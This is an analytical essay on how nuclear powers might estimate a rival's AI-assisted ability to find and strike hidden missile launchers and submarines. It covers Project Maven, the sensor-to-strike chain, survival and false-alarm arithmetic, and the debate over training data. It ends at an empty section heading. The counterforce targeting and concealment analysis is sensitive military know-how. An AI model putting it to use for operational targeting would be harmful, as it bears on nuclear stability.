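# Estimating how well an adversary's AI can find and target nuclear forces

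## Nuclear retaliation, targeting systems and what intelligence can count

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat depends on a second-strike force, which is the nuclear weapons that a state expects to survive an attack and to have available for retaliation. A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy all, or nearly all, of an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent uses them.

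Several nuclear powers protect at least part of their second-strike force by hiding it on trucks that move around the countryside or in submarines at sea. These states have to estimate how well a rival could find what they have hidden. They can count many of the rival's satellites and missiles, but they cannot see from outside how well the rival's software turns sensor data into target locations. Artificial intelligence now does a growing part of that work.

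China is in this position today, with the United States as the searching state. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Chinese military researchers worry that AI could help US forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Two of them, at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, wrote that the United States could shorten its nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The studies are good evidence of what Chinese researchers fear but much weaker evidence of what American systems can do, since the researchers are guessing from outside.

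A state that underestimates how well a rival's AI can find and target its nuclear forces may leave them exposed, while one that overestimates it may build more weapons than it needs or keep them on hair-trigger alert. Horowitz (2026) adds that states with more confidence in their second strike are less likely to adopt AI in ways that could cause a crisis to escalate at machine speed.

### How nuclear weapons survive

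In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, the political scientist Daryl Press gives three physical reasons why disarming strikes have been so hard. Nuclear weapons are small, so they are easy to hide. Each one is so destructive that an attacker who misses even a few may face catastrophe. And the weapons that survive will probably reach their targets, because missile defences let some through.

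Experts disagree about how likely retaliation must be before it deters. Some think even a small chance of losing a city or two will stop a rational leader. Others answer that deterrence must also work on an enraged or desperate enemy in the middle of a war, so retaliation should be close to assured. Press observes that nearly all nuclear-armed governments hold their own forces to this stricter standard. China was the exception for years but has been moving toward it.

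States have three main ways of basing missiles, and each survives by different means.

A silo is a reinforced underground shaft. Its location is well known, and it survives by being hard to destroy. Silos protect missiles less well than they used to because the missiles aimed at them have become more accurate. By Press's figures, two warheads from American Minuteman III missiles had about a 79% chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96% chance today. The calculation assumes a 335-kiloton warhead and a median miss distance that has fallen from 183 metres to about 120. The change is larger for missiles fired from submarines. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 policy brief by Press and Keir Lieber, puts the chance that one such warhead destroys a hardened silo at about 9% in 1985 and about 90% at the time of writing. As silos become easier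 to destroy, a state's ability to retaliate depends more on the weapons it hides.

A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a missile. Russia and China field them, but the United States does not. The vehicle has little protection, so an attacker who knows where it is can destroy it easily. It survives by moving and hiding. Crews park under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and drive in short bursts at night or under heavy cloud. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles.

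A missile submarine survives by hiding in a very large volume of water. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained why submarines are hard to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers rely mostly on sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it while noise from shipping and other sources masks it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a disarming strike may fail if even one escapes.

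### From sensor to strike

Finding a hidden weapon is one part of a longer task. To destroy a mobile launcher that has left its base, the searching state has to complete every link in a chain:

1. Sense: a satellite, drone, microphone or radio receiver collects a signal from the right place at the right time.
2. Detect: an analyst or a program picks out something in the signal that might be a vehicle.
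3. Identify: the analyst or program decides whether the vehicle is a launcher, a timber lorry or a decoy.
4. Fuse: the system combines reports from different sensors into one picture of where objects are and what they are. A radar image, an intercepted radio call and last month's record of the unit's habits may each prove little alone.
5. Track: the system keeps hold of the launcher as it moves, including through gaps in coverage.
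6. Decide: commanders judge that the picture is good enough, choose weapons and obtain authority to fire.
7. Strike: the weapon arrives before the launcher has moved out of its reach.

Two numbers describe how well a system identifies targets. The detection probability is the chance that it finds a real target and identifies it correctly in a given search. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that it wrongly reports as targets. Neither number means much on its own, because a searcher can usually raise the detection probability by accepting a higher false-alarm rate.

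AI is used mostly in the middle of the chain, where it sorts images and sound recordings for possible targets, classifies them, and links reports that no human staff would have time to compare. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, uses American car insurance to explain how these reports are combined. An insurer's phone app collects satellite positioning and mobile network data, from which the company builds a pattern of each customer's driving that is detailed enough to tell whether a parent or a teenager is at the wheel. Bracken argues that the same approach, using data from drones, space sensors and hacked phones, makes it possible to track military targets that nobody could reliably follow until recently. The analogy is imperfect because the driver has installed the app and wants the discount, while a missile crew tries to give off no signal, or a false one.

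AI can also help at the "decide" link, by drafting and comparing plans. It helps less at the two ends of the chain. Better software can get more out of a faint signal but cannot recover one that no sensor picked up, and it does not make a missile already in flight arrive sooner.

A system of this kind is already in routine use. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning for much of its initial processing of satellite imagery, because there are now far too many images for people to go through. Those images are the basis for much American targeting, nuclear and non-nuclear, so AI already has a place in nuclear planning. Long gives no detection or false-alarm rates, which a defending state would most like to know. Scharre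 and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon has also used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran.

The technology builds on older tracking methods. According to Press, the United States hunted Soviet submarines in the Cold War by watching them for years in peacetime. It learned their patrol areas, preferred routes and communication times, placed sensors where they had to pass, and practised following them. Press therefore warns against judging any new sensor in isolation, because one that would be useless for searching a whole ocean may help a navy that already knows roughly where to look.

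### What satellites could count

The nuclear age also stimulated the development of satellites that monitor an adversary's forces (Fetter, 2024). Before these satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American estimates of Soviet missile numbers could be badly wrong, as they were during the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961.

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union trusted their satellites enough to rely on them to verify arms treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Interim Agreement on offensive arms, both signed that year, left verification to each side's "national technical means". The phrase covers photographic satellites and other remote collection, such as radar and the interception of radio signals from missile tests. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's collection or to use deliberate concealment to defeat it.

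The negotiators set limits on things that satellites could see. The Interim Agreement capped launchers, meaning silos and submarine launch tubes, but not the warheads on the missiles or the spare missiles in storage. Silos are easy to count because they take months to build, with excavation, concrete and new roads, and they stay in place, so a satellite that misses one can photograph it a week later. Submarines disappear on patrol, but shipyards build them slowly in known places and crews bring them back to known ports. More recently, outsiders were able to count the roughly 320 silos that China has built in its northern deserts.

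Mobile launchers were harder to count, so the superpowers needed each other's help. The 1991 START treaty required each side, on request, to display its road-mobile launchers in the open for the other's satellites, and it added inspections on the ground. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

For much of the Cold War, each side could also use a count of launchers to judge much of the danger to its own silos. Press points out that only nuclear weapons could destroy a hardened silo, and that an attacker typically needed several for each one. Equal cuts therefore removed weapons needed for a disarming strike as well as targets, and could leave both sides safer. Counts were much less useful for judging the danger to submarines. Press writes that in some periods the United States was trailing all Soviet submarines, and that Moscow often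 did not know the situation at sea. Both sides knew how many boats the other had, but the Soviet Union had no measure of how well the American search was working.

AI widens that gap between what a state can count and what it needs to know. In the same Federation of American Scientists volume as Long, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment compares computing power with the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. Inspectors can say largely in advance what quantity of nuclear material is significant, and then account for it. Nobody can set a similar threshold for computing power, because data quality, training methods and system design also matter considerably.

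### The dispute over hidden forces

Analysts disagree about whether AI will make hidden nuclear forces findable. Lieber and Press started the current debate in 2017. According to the Belfer Center brief, they argue that accurate weapons have undermined hardening and that better sensing is eroding concealment. They point to improved radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, to collection across more of the electromagnetic spectrum, and to faster processing and transmission of the data. In their view, mobile forces are becoming easier to find, but finding them "remains a major challenge".

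Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the requirements of a disarming strike have been too expensive to meet, rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A state with a large lead in AI could then afford a dense constellation of radar satellites, which might spot launchers on roads and, in some conditions, the surface wakes of submarines. It could also afford underwater drones to keep following the submarines. The argument depends largely on whether AI can take over most aerospace engineering work, and on whether that makes the finished hardware cheap enough. Pimpale supports the second point with the accounts of two launch companies, which show research and development at 28% to 48% of spending. These figures make large savings plausible,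 but a tenfold fall in cost would also require deep cuts in the rest of the spending.

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, replied to these arguments in the 80,000 Hours interview. They accept that AI will improve the search for nuclear forces, but argue that an attacker needs something close to 100% certainty of hitting every submarine, launcher and silo at about the same time, and has no way to rehearse. The defending state can add doubt cheaply with netting, decoys and faster trucks. Lalwani doubts that a president who was told an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons would risk the country on that claim. They also concede that there might be dangerous periods if AI advanced faster than defending states could adapt, and that a very fast advance could change their conclusion.

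Most recent assessments suggest that missile submarines will remain hard to find in the near term. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Eli Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found no meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that are survivable today. Only AI processing of passive sonar (listening without sending out a pulse) offered a real improvement, and it was incremental. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) likewise concludes that physics, for now, keeps the seas far from transparent. By contrast, an article from City St George's, a London university, forecasts that by the 2030s the oceans may be as open to sensors as radar made the skies.

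Some of this disagreement is about how much of an arsenal an attacker needs to find. If even a tenth of the arsenal getting through would be intolerable, a search that finds 90% of it is of little use. But American policy has long put value on limiting damage, and by that standard losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A defending state therefore has to consider what its rival could achieve by finding only part of its arsenal, as well as whether the rival could find all of it.

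The two camps nearly agree on how little an outsider can know. Press, who thinks nuclear forces are getting easier to find, writes that nobody outside a few Pentagon offices can precisely measure the balance between finding and hiding them, and that Russia and China are probably unsure how survivable their own forces are. Winter-Levy, who thinks nuclear forces will remain able to hide, told 80,000 Hours that a large improvement in how the United States processes intelligence it already collects could be relatively invisible to its adversaries.

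Performance here can mean the share of the hidden force that the searching state could, at a moment of its choosing, locate well enough to strike. What probability should a defending state assign to that share being a tenth, a half, nine tenths or all of the force, and on what evidence?

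## What can and cannot be seen of an AI targeting system

A defending state cannot observe that share directly, so it has to start from the parts of the rival's targeting system, some of which are much easier to see than others. The best-known example of such a system is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. According to Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, every US combatant command now uses the project's main software, the Maven Smart System, which also supports operations against Iran.

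Maven takes in satellite pictures and video, radar and infrared data, phone locations and social media posts. Computer vision models pick out equipment such as tanks and aircraft. According to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, the software then draws a map that outlines potential targets in yellow and friendly forces, schools and hospitals in blue. People review the output before they authorise a response.

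Another state's system would need roughly the same parts. From outside, they look like this:

| Part | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other sensors | Satellite launches, orbits and approximate size; some aircraft and drones; very few undersea microphones | Image quality, where the sensors point, and how much of the data anyone uses |
| Computing hardware | Large data centres, their power supply and many chip purchases | Which machines work on targeting (a finished model needs far less hardware to run than to train) |
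| Training data | Little, apart from labelling contracts and an occasional published total | Whether the data include the defending state's own launchers, in its own terrain, under netting |
| Trained model | Almost nothing | Detection probability and false-alarm rate |
| Links between the parts | Ground stations, antennas, relay satellites and some radio traffic | Which data reach which program, how late they arrive, and whether the links would withstand jamming |
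| Operators | Units, headquarters, exercises and rough numbers | Skill, and how often people accept a wrong suggestion or reject a right one |
| Weapons | Most missiles, aircraft and ships, and many flight tests | How quickly crews can redirect a weapon to a target that has moved |

A defending state can most easily observe an adversary's sensors and weapons, which are large physical objects. The steps between them are the hardest to observe, because a trained model is a computer file that its owner can copy to a hundred headquarters without moving anything a satellite could photograph.

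Outsiders may learn little even from the numbers they have, such as the count of labelled images. An expert who tested early versions of Maven thought they were "not very good at all", according to the Bloomberg podcast transcribed in Metacast's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project*. The Pentagon had no collection of labelled tank images comparable to what the internet offered for cats and traffic lights. The project later built one, which Wikipedia's *Project Maven* article says holds at least 4 million images. A Chinese planner would care much more about how many of those images show a Chinese launcher parked under a bridge, and that number is not public.

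Counting operators has also become less useful. In 2003 the US military's targeting cell for the Iraq war had 2,000 people. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that an Army team using Maven recently matched or exceeded that cell's performance with 20 people (Breaking Defense, 2025). An outsider who judged capacity by the number of analysts would have greatly underestimated the Army team.

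### Why outsiders do not know how well it works

Much of the difficulty is ordinary secrecy. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has set formal criteria and accredited two imagery models, so it presumably holds test scores for them. But in an interview about Maven in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, the measure of progress given "at the unclassified level" was latency, the delay before the software produces its detections. Latency had improved by 80% in a year, but it does not measure how many of the detections are right. Jon Bateman, who hosts a Carnegie Endowment podcast, complained in 2026 that the US government will not tell the public what its main AI systems do in war, or whether they work at all.

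Sometimes even the owner does not know how well the system works, because nobody has run it against the real target. In a 2020 exercise at a US Army base in North Carolina, an AI program scanned satellite pictures and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the target, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The exercise showed that the links between the program, the soldiers and the launcher worked, but it did not test the program against a crew that was trying to hide.

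Satellites can photograph a rival's launchers on exercise in peacetime, which fills part of this gap, but crews may behave differently in a war. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study by the research organisation CNA, point out that crises and wars are rare, so most of the available training data come from peacetime. If the enemy's wartime tactics match neither its peacetime habits nor what the developers anticipated, the AI may fail to recognise the difference. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that the US Defense Department lacks the analytical tools to assure AI's accuracy in the field, and that its current efforts will not produce the tools to predict AI's effects in sensitive combat decisions.

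Performance also changes whenever the owner updates the software, which requires no new satellite, missile or building. Maven's founders planned to retrain its models constantly on fresh data. A more recent and larger change came when the Pentagon added language models. Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before that and 5,000 afterwards, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson (GZERO Media, 2026).

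These obstacles call for different remedies. A spy could in principle steal a secret test report, but if the tests used old tanks on a training range, the report would not show a defending state how well the system can find its nuclear forces. If the tests took place last spring, the report may describe a model that is no longer in use.

### Why a score depends on the target

The best-known public scores for Maven come from an early 2024 Bloomberg report, which the Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* relayed. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and about 30% on a snowy day.

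These scores are now old, were reported without a false-alarm rate, and concern tanks, which depend less on hiding than missile launchers do. Later public figures for Maven mostly measure speed and volume, such as the rise to 5,000 targets a day. A system could process five times as many targets with the same error rate.

The fall from 60% to 30% still matters because the software was the same in both cases and only the scene had changed. If it snows on half the days in a region, the average score would be 45%, but the score on any given day would be either 60% or 30%. Which score is relevant depends partly on which state can choose its timing. A searching state might wait for clear weather to attack, while a defending state might wait for snow to move its launchers.

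Terrain and target type have the same kind of effect. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point writes that algorithms can beat people at sorting masses of images, though not necessarily in accuracy, and that they help where "definable signatures exist". A signature is a feature that reliably sets the target apart, such as a vehicle's length or the way it reflects radar. Forces conceal a target by trying to remove its signature or put it on something else. Manson told The Wire China that Maven has moved from the deserts of the American counterterrorism wars to the South China Sea. A score from the first setting is a poor guide to how well the system works in the second.

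Test designers can also shift a score by choosing easier or harder pictures. MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* describes work in which researchers timed how long people needed to see a picture before they could name the object in it. Standard test sets turned out to contain mostly easy pictures, and larger models had improved a good deal on those but less on harder ones. Camouflage is meant to make a launcher hard to recognize in a photograph.

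An estimate of detection probability therefore applies only to a particular search system, facing particular concealment, under stated conditions. A missile brigade can change how well a rival's software performs by changing its netting. Neither government has all the information needed for the estimate, because the searching state knows its own sensors and models but has to guess how the other side's crews will hide in a war, and the defending state has to guess at the models.

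### How hard measurement is with full access

Access to the system would remove the secrecy but leave much uncertainty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, can run public models as often as it likes, and companies sometimes give it private data. Its main measure, the time horizon, is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models are rapidly improving at work relevant to AI research and that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

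One cause is that models outgrow the tests. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The analyst's choices also matter more as models approach the top of a test. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting a single modelling mistake lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%.

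Outsiders who reanalysed the data found that the growth trend is more certain than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that the scale is also uneven, because going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

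METR had still more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but could say only that it was plausible those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

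Finding a launcher in a photograph is much easier to score than the acceleration of research, because the photograph has a right answer. An owner with enough labelled pictures can test a model quickly and cheaply, but showing that it is highly reliable takes many more trials. METR does not publish a time horizon for 99% success, partly because an accurate estimate would similarly require many more tasks. If a system's true detection probability is 99%, the chance that it finds *n* targets in a row is 0.99 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% only when *n* reaches 299. An owner would therefore need about 300 successes without a miss to be 95% confident that the system finds at least 99% of such targets. The trials would also have to be independent. Three hundred pictures taken in one valley on one clear morning would not be, since a single change in the weather could affect them all.

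A targeting system's misses are harder to study than its finds. When the system reports a launcher, the system's owner can check the spot with another sensor. To discover what the system missed, the owner needs ground truth, meaning the true location and identity of the targets, and only the defending state has that for a hidden nuclear force. A good count of the launchers that state has built would show how many the system missed, but not where they were or why it failed to find them.

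### Whether missiles were any easier to judge

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AI as a technology that "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and says current assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. It predicts that governments will reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, so two sides might go to war with each believing it had a good chance of winning. The paper supports its claim about assessments with two papers on the quality of AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Neither is about military systems, so applying the claim to targeting is an inference, though METR's difficulties make it a reasonable one.

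McDonnell and colleagues had reached a similar view three years earlier in a study for the US State Department. They found that AI can add to the "opacity of military power" because software can raise or lower a force's capabilities in ways that are hard to observe, and because outsiders struggle to judge how well people and machines work together. A leader might then wrongly believe that a nuclear attack would bring an advantage. The finding is an informed judgement based on a literature review, further research on how the three powers use AI, and two day-long expert workshops, rather than on measurements of any system.

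McDonnell and colleagues also concede that the military balance is always difficult to assess, even when the number of tanks and the training of ships' crews are in plain view. A sceptic could add that nobody could photograph a missile's accuracy or reliability from orbit either, and that American analysts at times misjudged the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Americans also had doubts about their own missiles, because crews test-fired them across the Pacific and not along the polar routes they would have taken in a war. Moscow's uncertainty about how well the United States could track its submarines is an even closer precedent, since tracking depended as much on the noise of Soviet submarines as on the quality of American microphones.

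Most of this objection is correct. Secrecy, the lack of a realistic test and the dependence on the target's concealment are all older than AI. AI has made them matter more, though only in degree, because software now does more of the searching, for trucks as well as submarines. The phrase "easy counting" also makes past assessments sound easier than they were, because governments could never learn how good missiles were by counting them.

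Two differences look more like differences in kind, and the first concerns prediction. Press could calculate a missile's chance of destroying a silo from a few physical quantities, such as its accuracy in metres. No comparable formula predicts a model's score on launchers in a forest from its score on tanks in a desert. The problem is worse for AI in general. The forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark results can usually rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. A detection probability has a clear meaning, but it holds only for the conditions of the test.

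An owner can also improve and test a model without doing anything an outsider could watch. Making a missile more accurate required test flights, which rivals could monitor, whereas engineers can test a better detector indoors on stored pictures and send it to every headquarters the same week. Hidden improvement has some precedent in the Cold War, when navies improved their processing of sonar signals out of sight. But refitting a missile force took years, so an estimate of its accuracy could stay roughly right for much longer than an estimate of a detector's performance, which may be out of date before analysts finish writing it.

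## How detection rates translate into surviving missiles

Even if a defending state had an up-to-date detection probability, it would still have to turn it into a number of surviving missiles. The simplest way is to assume that the state has *N* mobile launchers, that the attacker has the same chance, *p*, of finding each one, independently of the others, and that the attacker destroys every launcher it finds. The expected number of surviving launchers is then *N*(1 − *p*), and the chance that none survives is *p* to the power *N*.

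The table gives the results for 100 launchers. Its last column gives the number of consecutive finds needed to show each *p* with 95% confidence.

| *p* | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives | Finds in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% | 29 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% | 59 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 299 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | 2,995 |

Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the expected number of survivors, but the chance that none survives stays below 1%. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999, a change of less than one percentage point, increases that chance from 37% to 90%.

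A test with 100 targets can't reliably distinguish a system that detects 99% of targets from one that detects 99.9%, because the weaker system has a 37% chance of finding all 100. Showing with 95% confidence that a system detects at least 99% of targets takes about 300 trials without a miss, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000. A single miss raises the requirement for 99% from 299 trials to 473. No state owns 3,000 mobile nuclear launchers, so a searching state would have to find the same ones repeatedly. A defending state could run trials on its own launchers, but only against its best guess at the rival's system.

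### When misses come together

The table assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', which is rarely true. In a common-mode failure, a single cause makes a system miss, or find, many targets together. A snowfall or a new type of netting could hide most of a force at once, and a stolen movement schedule could expose all of it.

Suppose a defending state has changed its netting and does not know whether the new material fools the rival's software. It considers a *p* of 0.99 and a *p* of 0.5 equally likely. The expected number of survivors out of 100 is 25.5, halfway between 1 and 50. The chance that none survives is about 18%, nearly all of it from the case where the netting fails. A system with a fixed *p* of 0.745 would also leave 25.5 expected survivors, but the chance that it finds every launcher is less than one in a trillion.

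The number of surviving missiles will be close to either 1 or 50, and almost never near the average of about 25. Averaging Maven's scores in clear weather and in snow is misleading for the same reason. The arithmetic is the same whether the uncertainty comes from the weather or from the defending state's ignorance of the rival's software.

Common-mode failure also affects how much a state gains by building more launchers. If misses are independent and *p* is 0.99, going from 100 launchers to 200 cuts the chance that none survives from 37% to 13%. If the rival has stolen the movement schedule for the whole force, the extra launchers add nothing. Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, argue that the survival of China's weapons depends little on the size of either arsenal and more on American intelligence. They counted about 5,244 American warheads and 500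 Chinese ones, and thought that changing either number by half would make little difference. That seems right for weapons the United States can locate. For hidden launchers, it depends on whether the misses are independent.

### From a sighting to a destroyed launcher

The calculation so far assumes that the attacker destroys every launcher it finds. In practice, every stage from sensor to strike has to succeed, and the probabilities multiply. If each of four stages succeeds 90% of the time, all four succeed only 66% of the time, which would leave about 34 launchers out of 100. To reach 99% overall, each stage would need to succeed about 99.75% of the time.

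Published estimates sometimes cover only one of these stages. In a well-known calculation about North Korea, Lieber and Press found that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90% of the country's roads on as many as 50 passes a day, and that eight drones could keep about 97% of the roads under constant watch. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, Loss (2019) criticizes the calculation for assuming that people or software correctly identify every launcher the sensors capture. If software identified nine in ten of them, the 97% would fall to about 87%.

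The remaining 3% of roads could also hold far more than 3% of the launchers if North Korean crews knew where the gaps were. MacDonald (2023) similarly argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that the wider literature vastly underestimates how hard launchers are to track, because it implicitly assumes that crews operate them badly. However, American forces in a real crisis would probably use much more than eight drones and the occasional satellite, as Loss accepts.

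A launcher that has been detected can also escape before a weapon arrives. At fifty passes a day, there is one about every 29 minutes, and a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can cover 19 kilometres in that time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. If its warhead could destroy any launcher within 5 kilometres, a crew that drove straight off at 40 kilometres an hour would be out of reach in under eight minutes. The attacker would need weapons much closer to the target, or a way to keep watching the launcher and redirect the weapon in flight.

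The United States is working to shorten the delay between a sighting and an order. A network of satellites that pass data to one another by laser can do this. The Space Development Agency (2026), which buys satellites for the US military, lists targeting mobile targets among the purposes of its new network of this kind.

Continuous tracking would help more, and radar satellites that detect moving vehicles could in principle provide it. These satellites compare the frequency of the returning signal with the one they sent and filter out everything that is standing still. Li and Wu describe designs from the 2000s with about 20 satellites, each able to follow a launcher for a little over ten minutes before handing it to the next. At ten minutes each, a full day of tracking takes 144 handovers. If each handover worked 99% of the time, the chance of tracking a single launcher all day would be about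 24%. A system that could recognise a launcher after losing it would do better, and AI may well help with that. But this kind of radar can't detect a launcher that is parked or driving at right angles to the beam.

As of 2024 the United States had tried for more than two decades to field a space-based radar tracking system without success, though it had recently renewed the effort. In *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald found that cheap or already available countermeasures would defeat such tracking, and judged it unlikely to meaningfully undermine mobile missiles.

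Missiles that survive the strike must still get past missile defences. Li and Wu put the American homeland system at between 44 and 64 interceptors. If the United States fired four at each incoming warhead, 64 interceptors could engage 16 warheads. That is a very small share of an arsenal of 500, but it would cover every surviving warhead if only ten single-warhead launchers escaped a first strike. This is why Chinese analysts worry about a defence that looks too small to matter. Interceptors can fail together too, because a decoy that fools one of the four will probably fool the others.

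### A hundred launchers among a million lorries

The searching state has to deal with false alarms as well as missed launchers. Lorries far outnumber launchers, so even a very low false-alarm rate produces a great many false reports.

Suppose 100 launchers are hidden in a country with a million lorries, and a system finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly reports 0.1% of the lorries. It produces 95 true reports and about 1,000 false ones, so about 9% of its reports are correct. An attacker who wanted to hit everything on the list would need nearly 1,100 warheads. Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, put the deployed American force at a little over 1,750 warheads.

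The searching state could set a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more launchers. Checking each report with a second sensor would work better. If the second sensor had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 90 true reports and only one false report would remain, though five more launchers would escape than with one sensor.

Different sensors often make the same mistake. The US Air Force's survey of the 1991 Gulf War, which Loss quotes, covers about 1,500 air strikes against Iraq's mobile launchers. Aircrews reported destroying around 80 launchers, but the survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of what they hit seems to have been decoys and other vehicles, including tanker trucks that looked the same as launchers on both infrared and radar. A second sensor would have done little to distinguish those trucks from launchers. The 1991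 hunt is very old evidence, and American forces prepared much more thoroughly for a repeat in 2003, but no Iraqi launchers appeared.

Kallenborn argues that analysts can also check the software's results by consulting other imagery and sending a drone to look again, so the software does not have to be right by itself. In the example, the software cuts the list from a million vehicles to about 1,100, which a large staff could check fairly quickly. However, the longer they take, the more time the launchers have to move.

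### Scarce training data

*Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?* (Loss and Johnson, 2019) makes the best-known technical case that AI will not solve this problem. Loss and Johnson note that developers can get as many photographs of commercial lorries as they need but very few of missile launchers, and those few may not include every type. A model trained on such a lopsided collection can score well by rarely reporting a launcher. In the example above, a program that called every vehicle a lorry would be right 99.99% of the time but would find no launchers. Developers can add artificial pictures of launchers, but Loss and Johnson expect that the model would then mistake lorries resembling those pictures for launchers.

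They add that a photograph shows a vehicle's shape but not its purpose, that a defending state will change its launchers' appearance or try to corrupt the training data, and that nobody can validate a system for a disarming strike because such a strike happens only once. They conclude that AI cannot reach near-perfect confidence in this setting and so will not threaten nuclear deterrence by itself.

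Parts of this argument are out of date. Developers now train large vision models on enormous collections of unlabelled pictures first, and such a model then needs far fewer labelled examples to learn a new object. The claim that AI could not learn a rich concept from a few examples was reasonable in 2019. The lopsided collection was never a complete obstacle either, because a developer can penalise a missed launcher much more heavily than a false report. This brings back the trade-off between misses and false alarms, but the searching state can choose the balance between them.

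Better collection also eases the shortage of training data. In a reply to the article a few weeks later, Kallenborn noted that the sensors that search for nuclear forces also gather such data. Drones had repeatedly appeared over the American submarine base at Bangor in Washington State, and whoever flew them could have filmed the submarines and recorded when they left. A system that combines reports from several sensors also has evidence beyond the vehicle's shape.

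Two of their theoretical points seem weak. They cite the result that no algorithm is best at every possible problem, but a searching state only needs one that works on launchers. They also argue that AI solutions scale badly, using the travelling salesman problem, in which the number of possible routes grows very quickly as cities are added. But checking two million photographs for launchers takes only about twice as long as checking one million.

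The points about the opponent and validation remain much stronger, because more capable models neither supply ground truth nor stop crews from changing their netting. Strikes on non-nuclear launchers, such as those in Iran, are only a partial substitute for a test. No published score measures how current models perform against nuclear launchers whose crews are trying to hide, so it is hard to say how much of the data problem remains.

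Some error may be unavoidable, but whether that keeps deterrence safe depends on how large the error is and how many launchers there are. If *p* is 0.99, the attacker has a 37% chance of finding all the launchers when there are 100 and a 90% chance when there are ten. Loss and Johnson acknowledge that states with small and vulnerable arsenals would find it hard to trust a promise not to target them.

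Kallenborn's main objection is that a searching state needs only one moment, perhaps a lucky one, when it knows where everything is, rather than a high *p* every day. This is a serious point, and it means that a defending state should care more about its worst day than its average one. But an attacker can exploit such a moment only by recognising it, which requires the same confidence in the system that is hard to establish by testing.

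### Models of China's force

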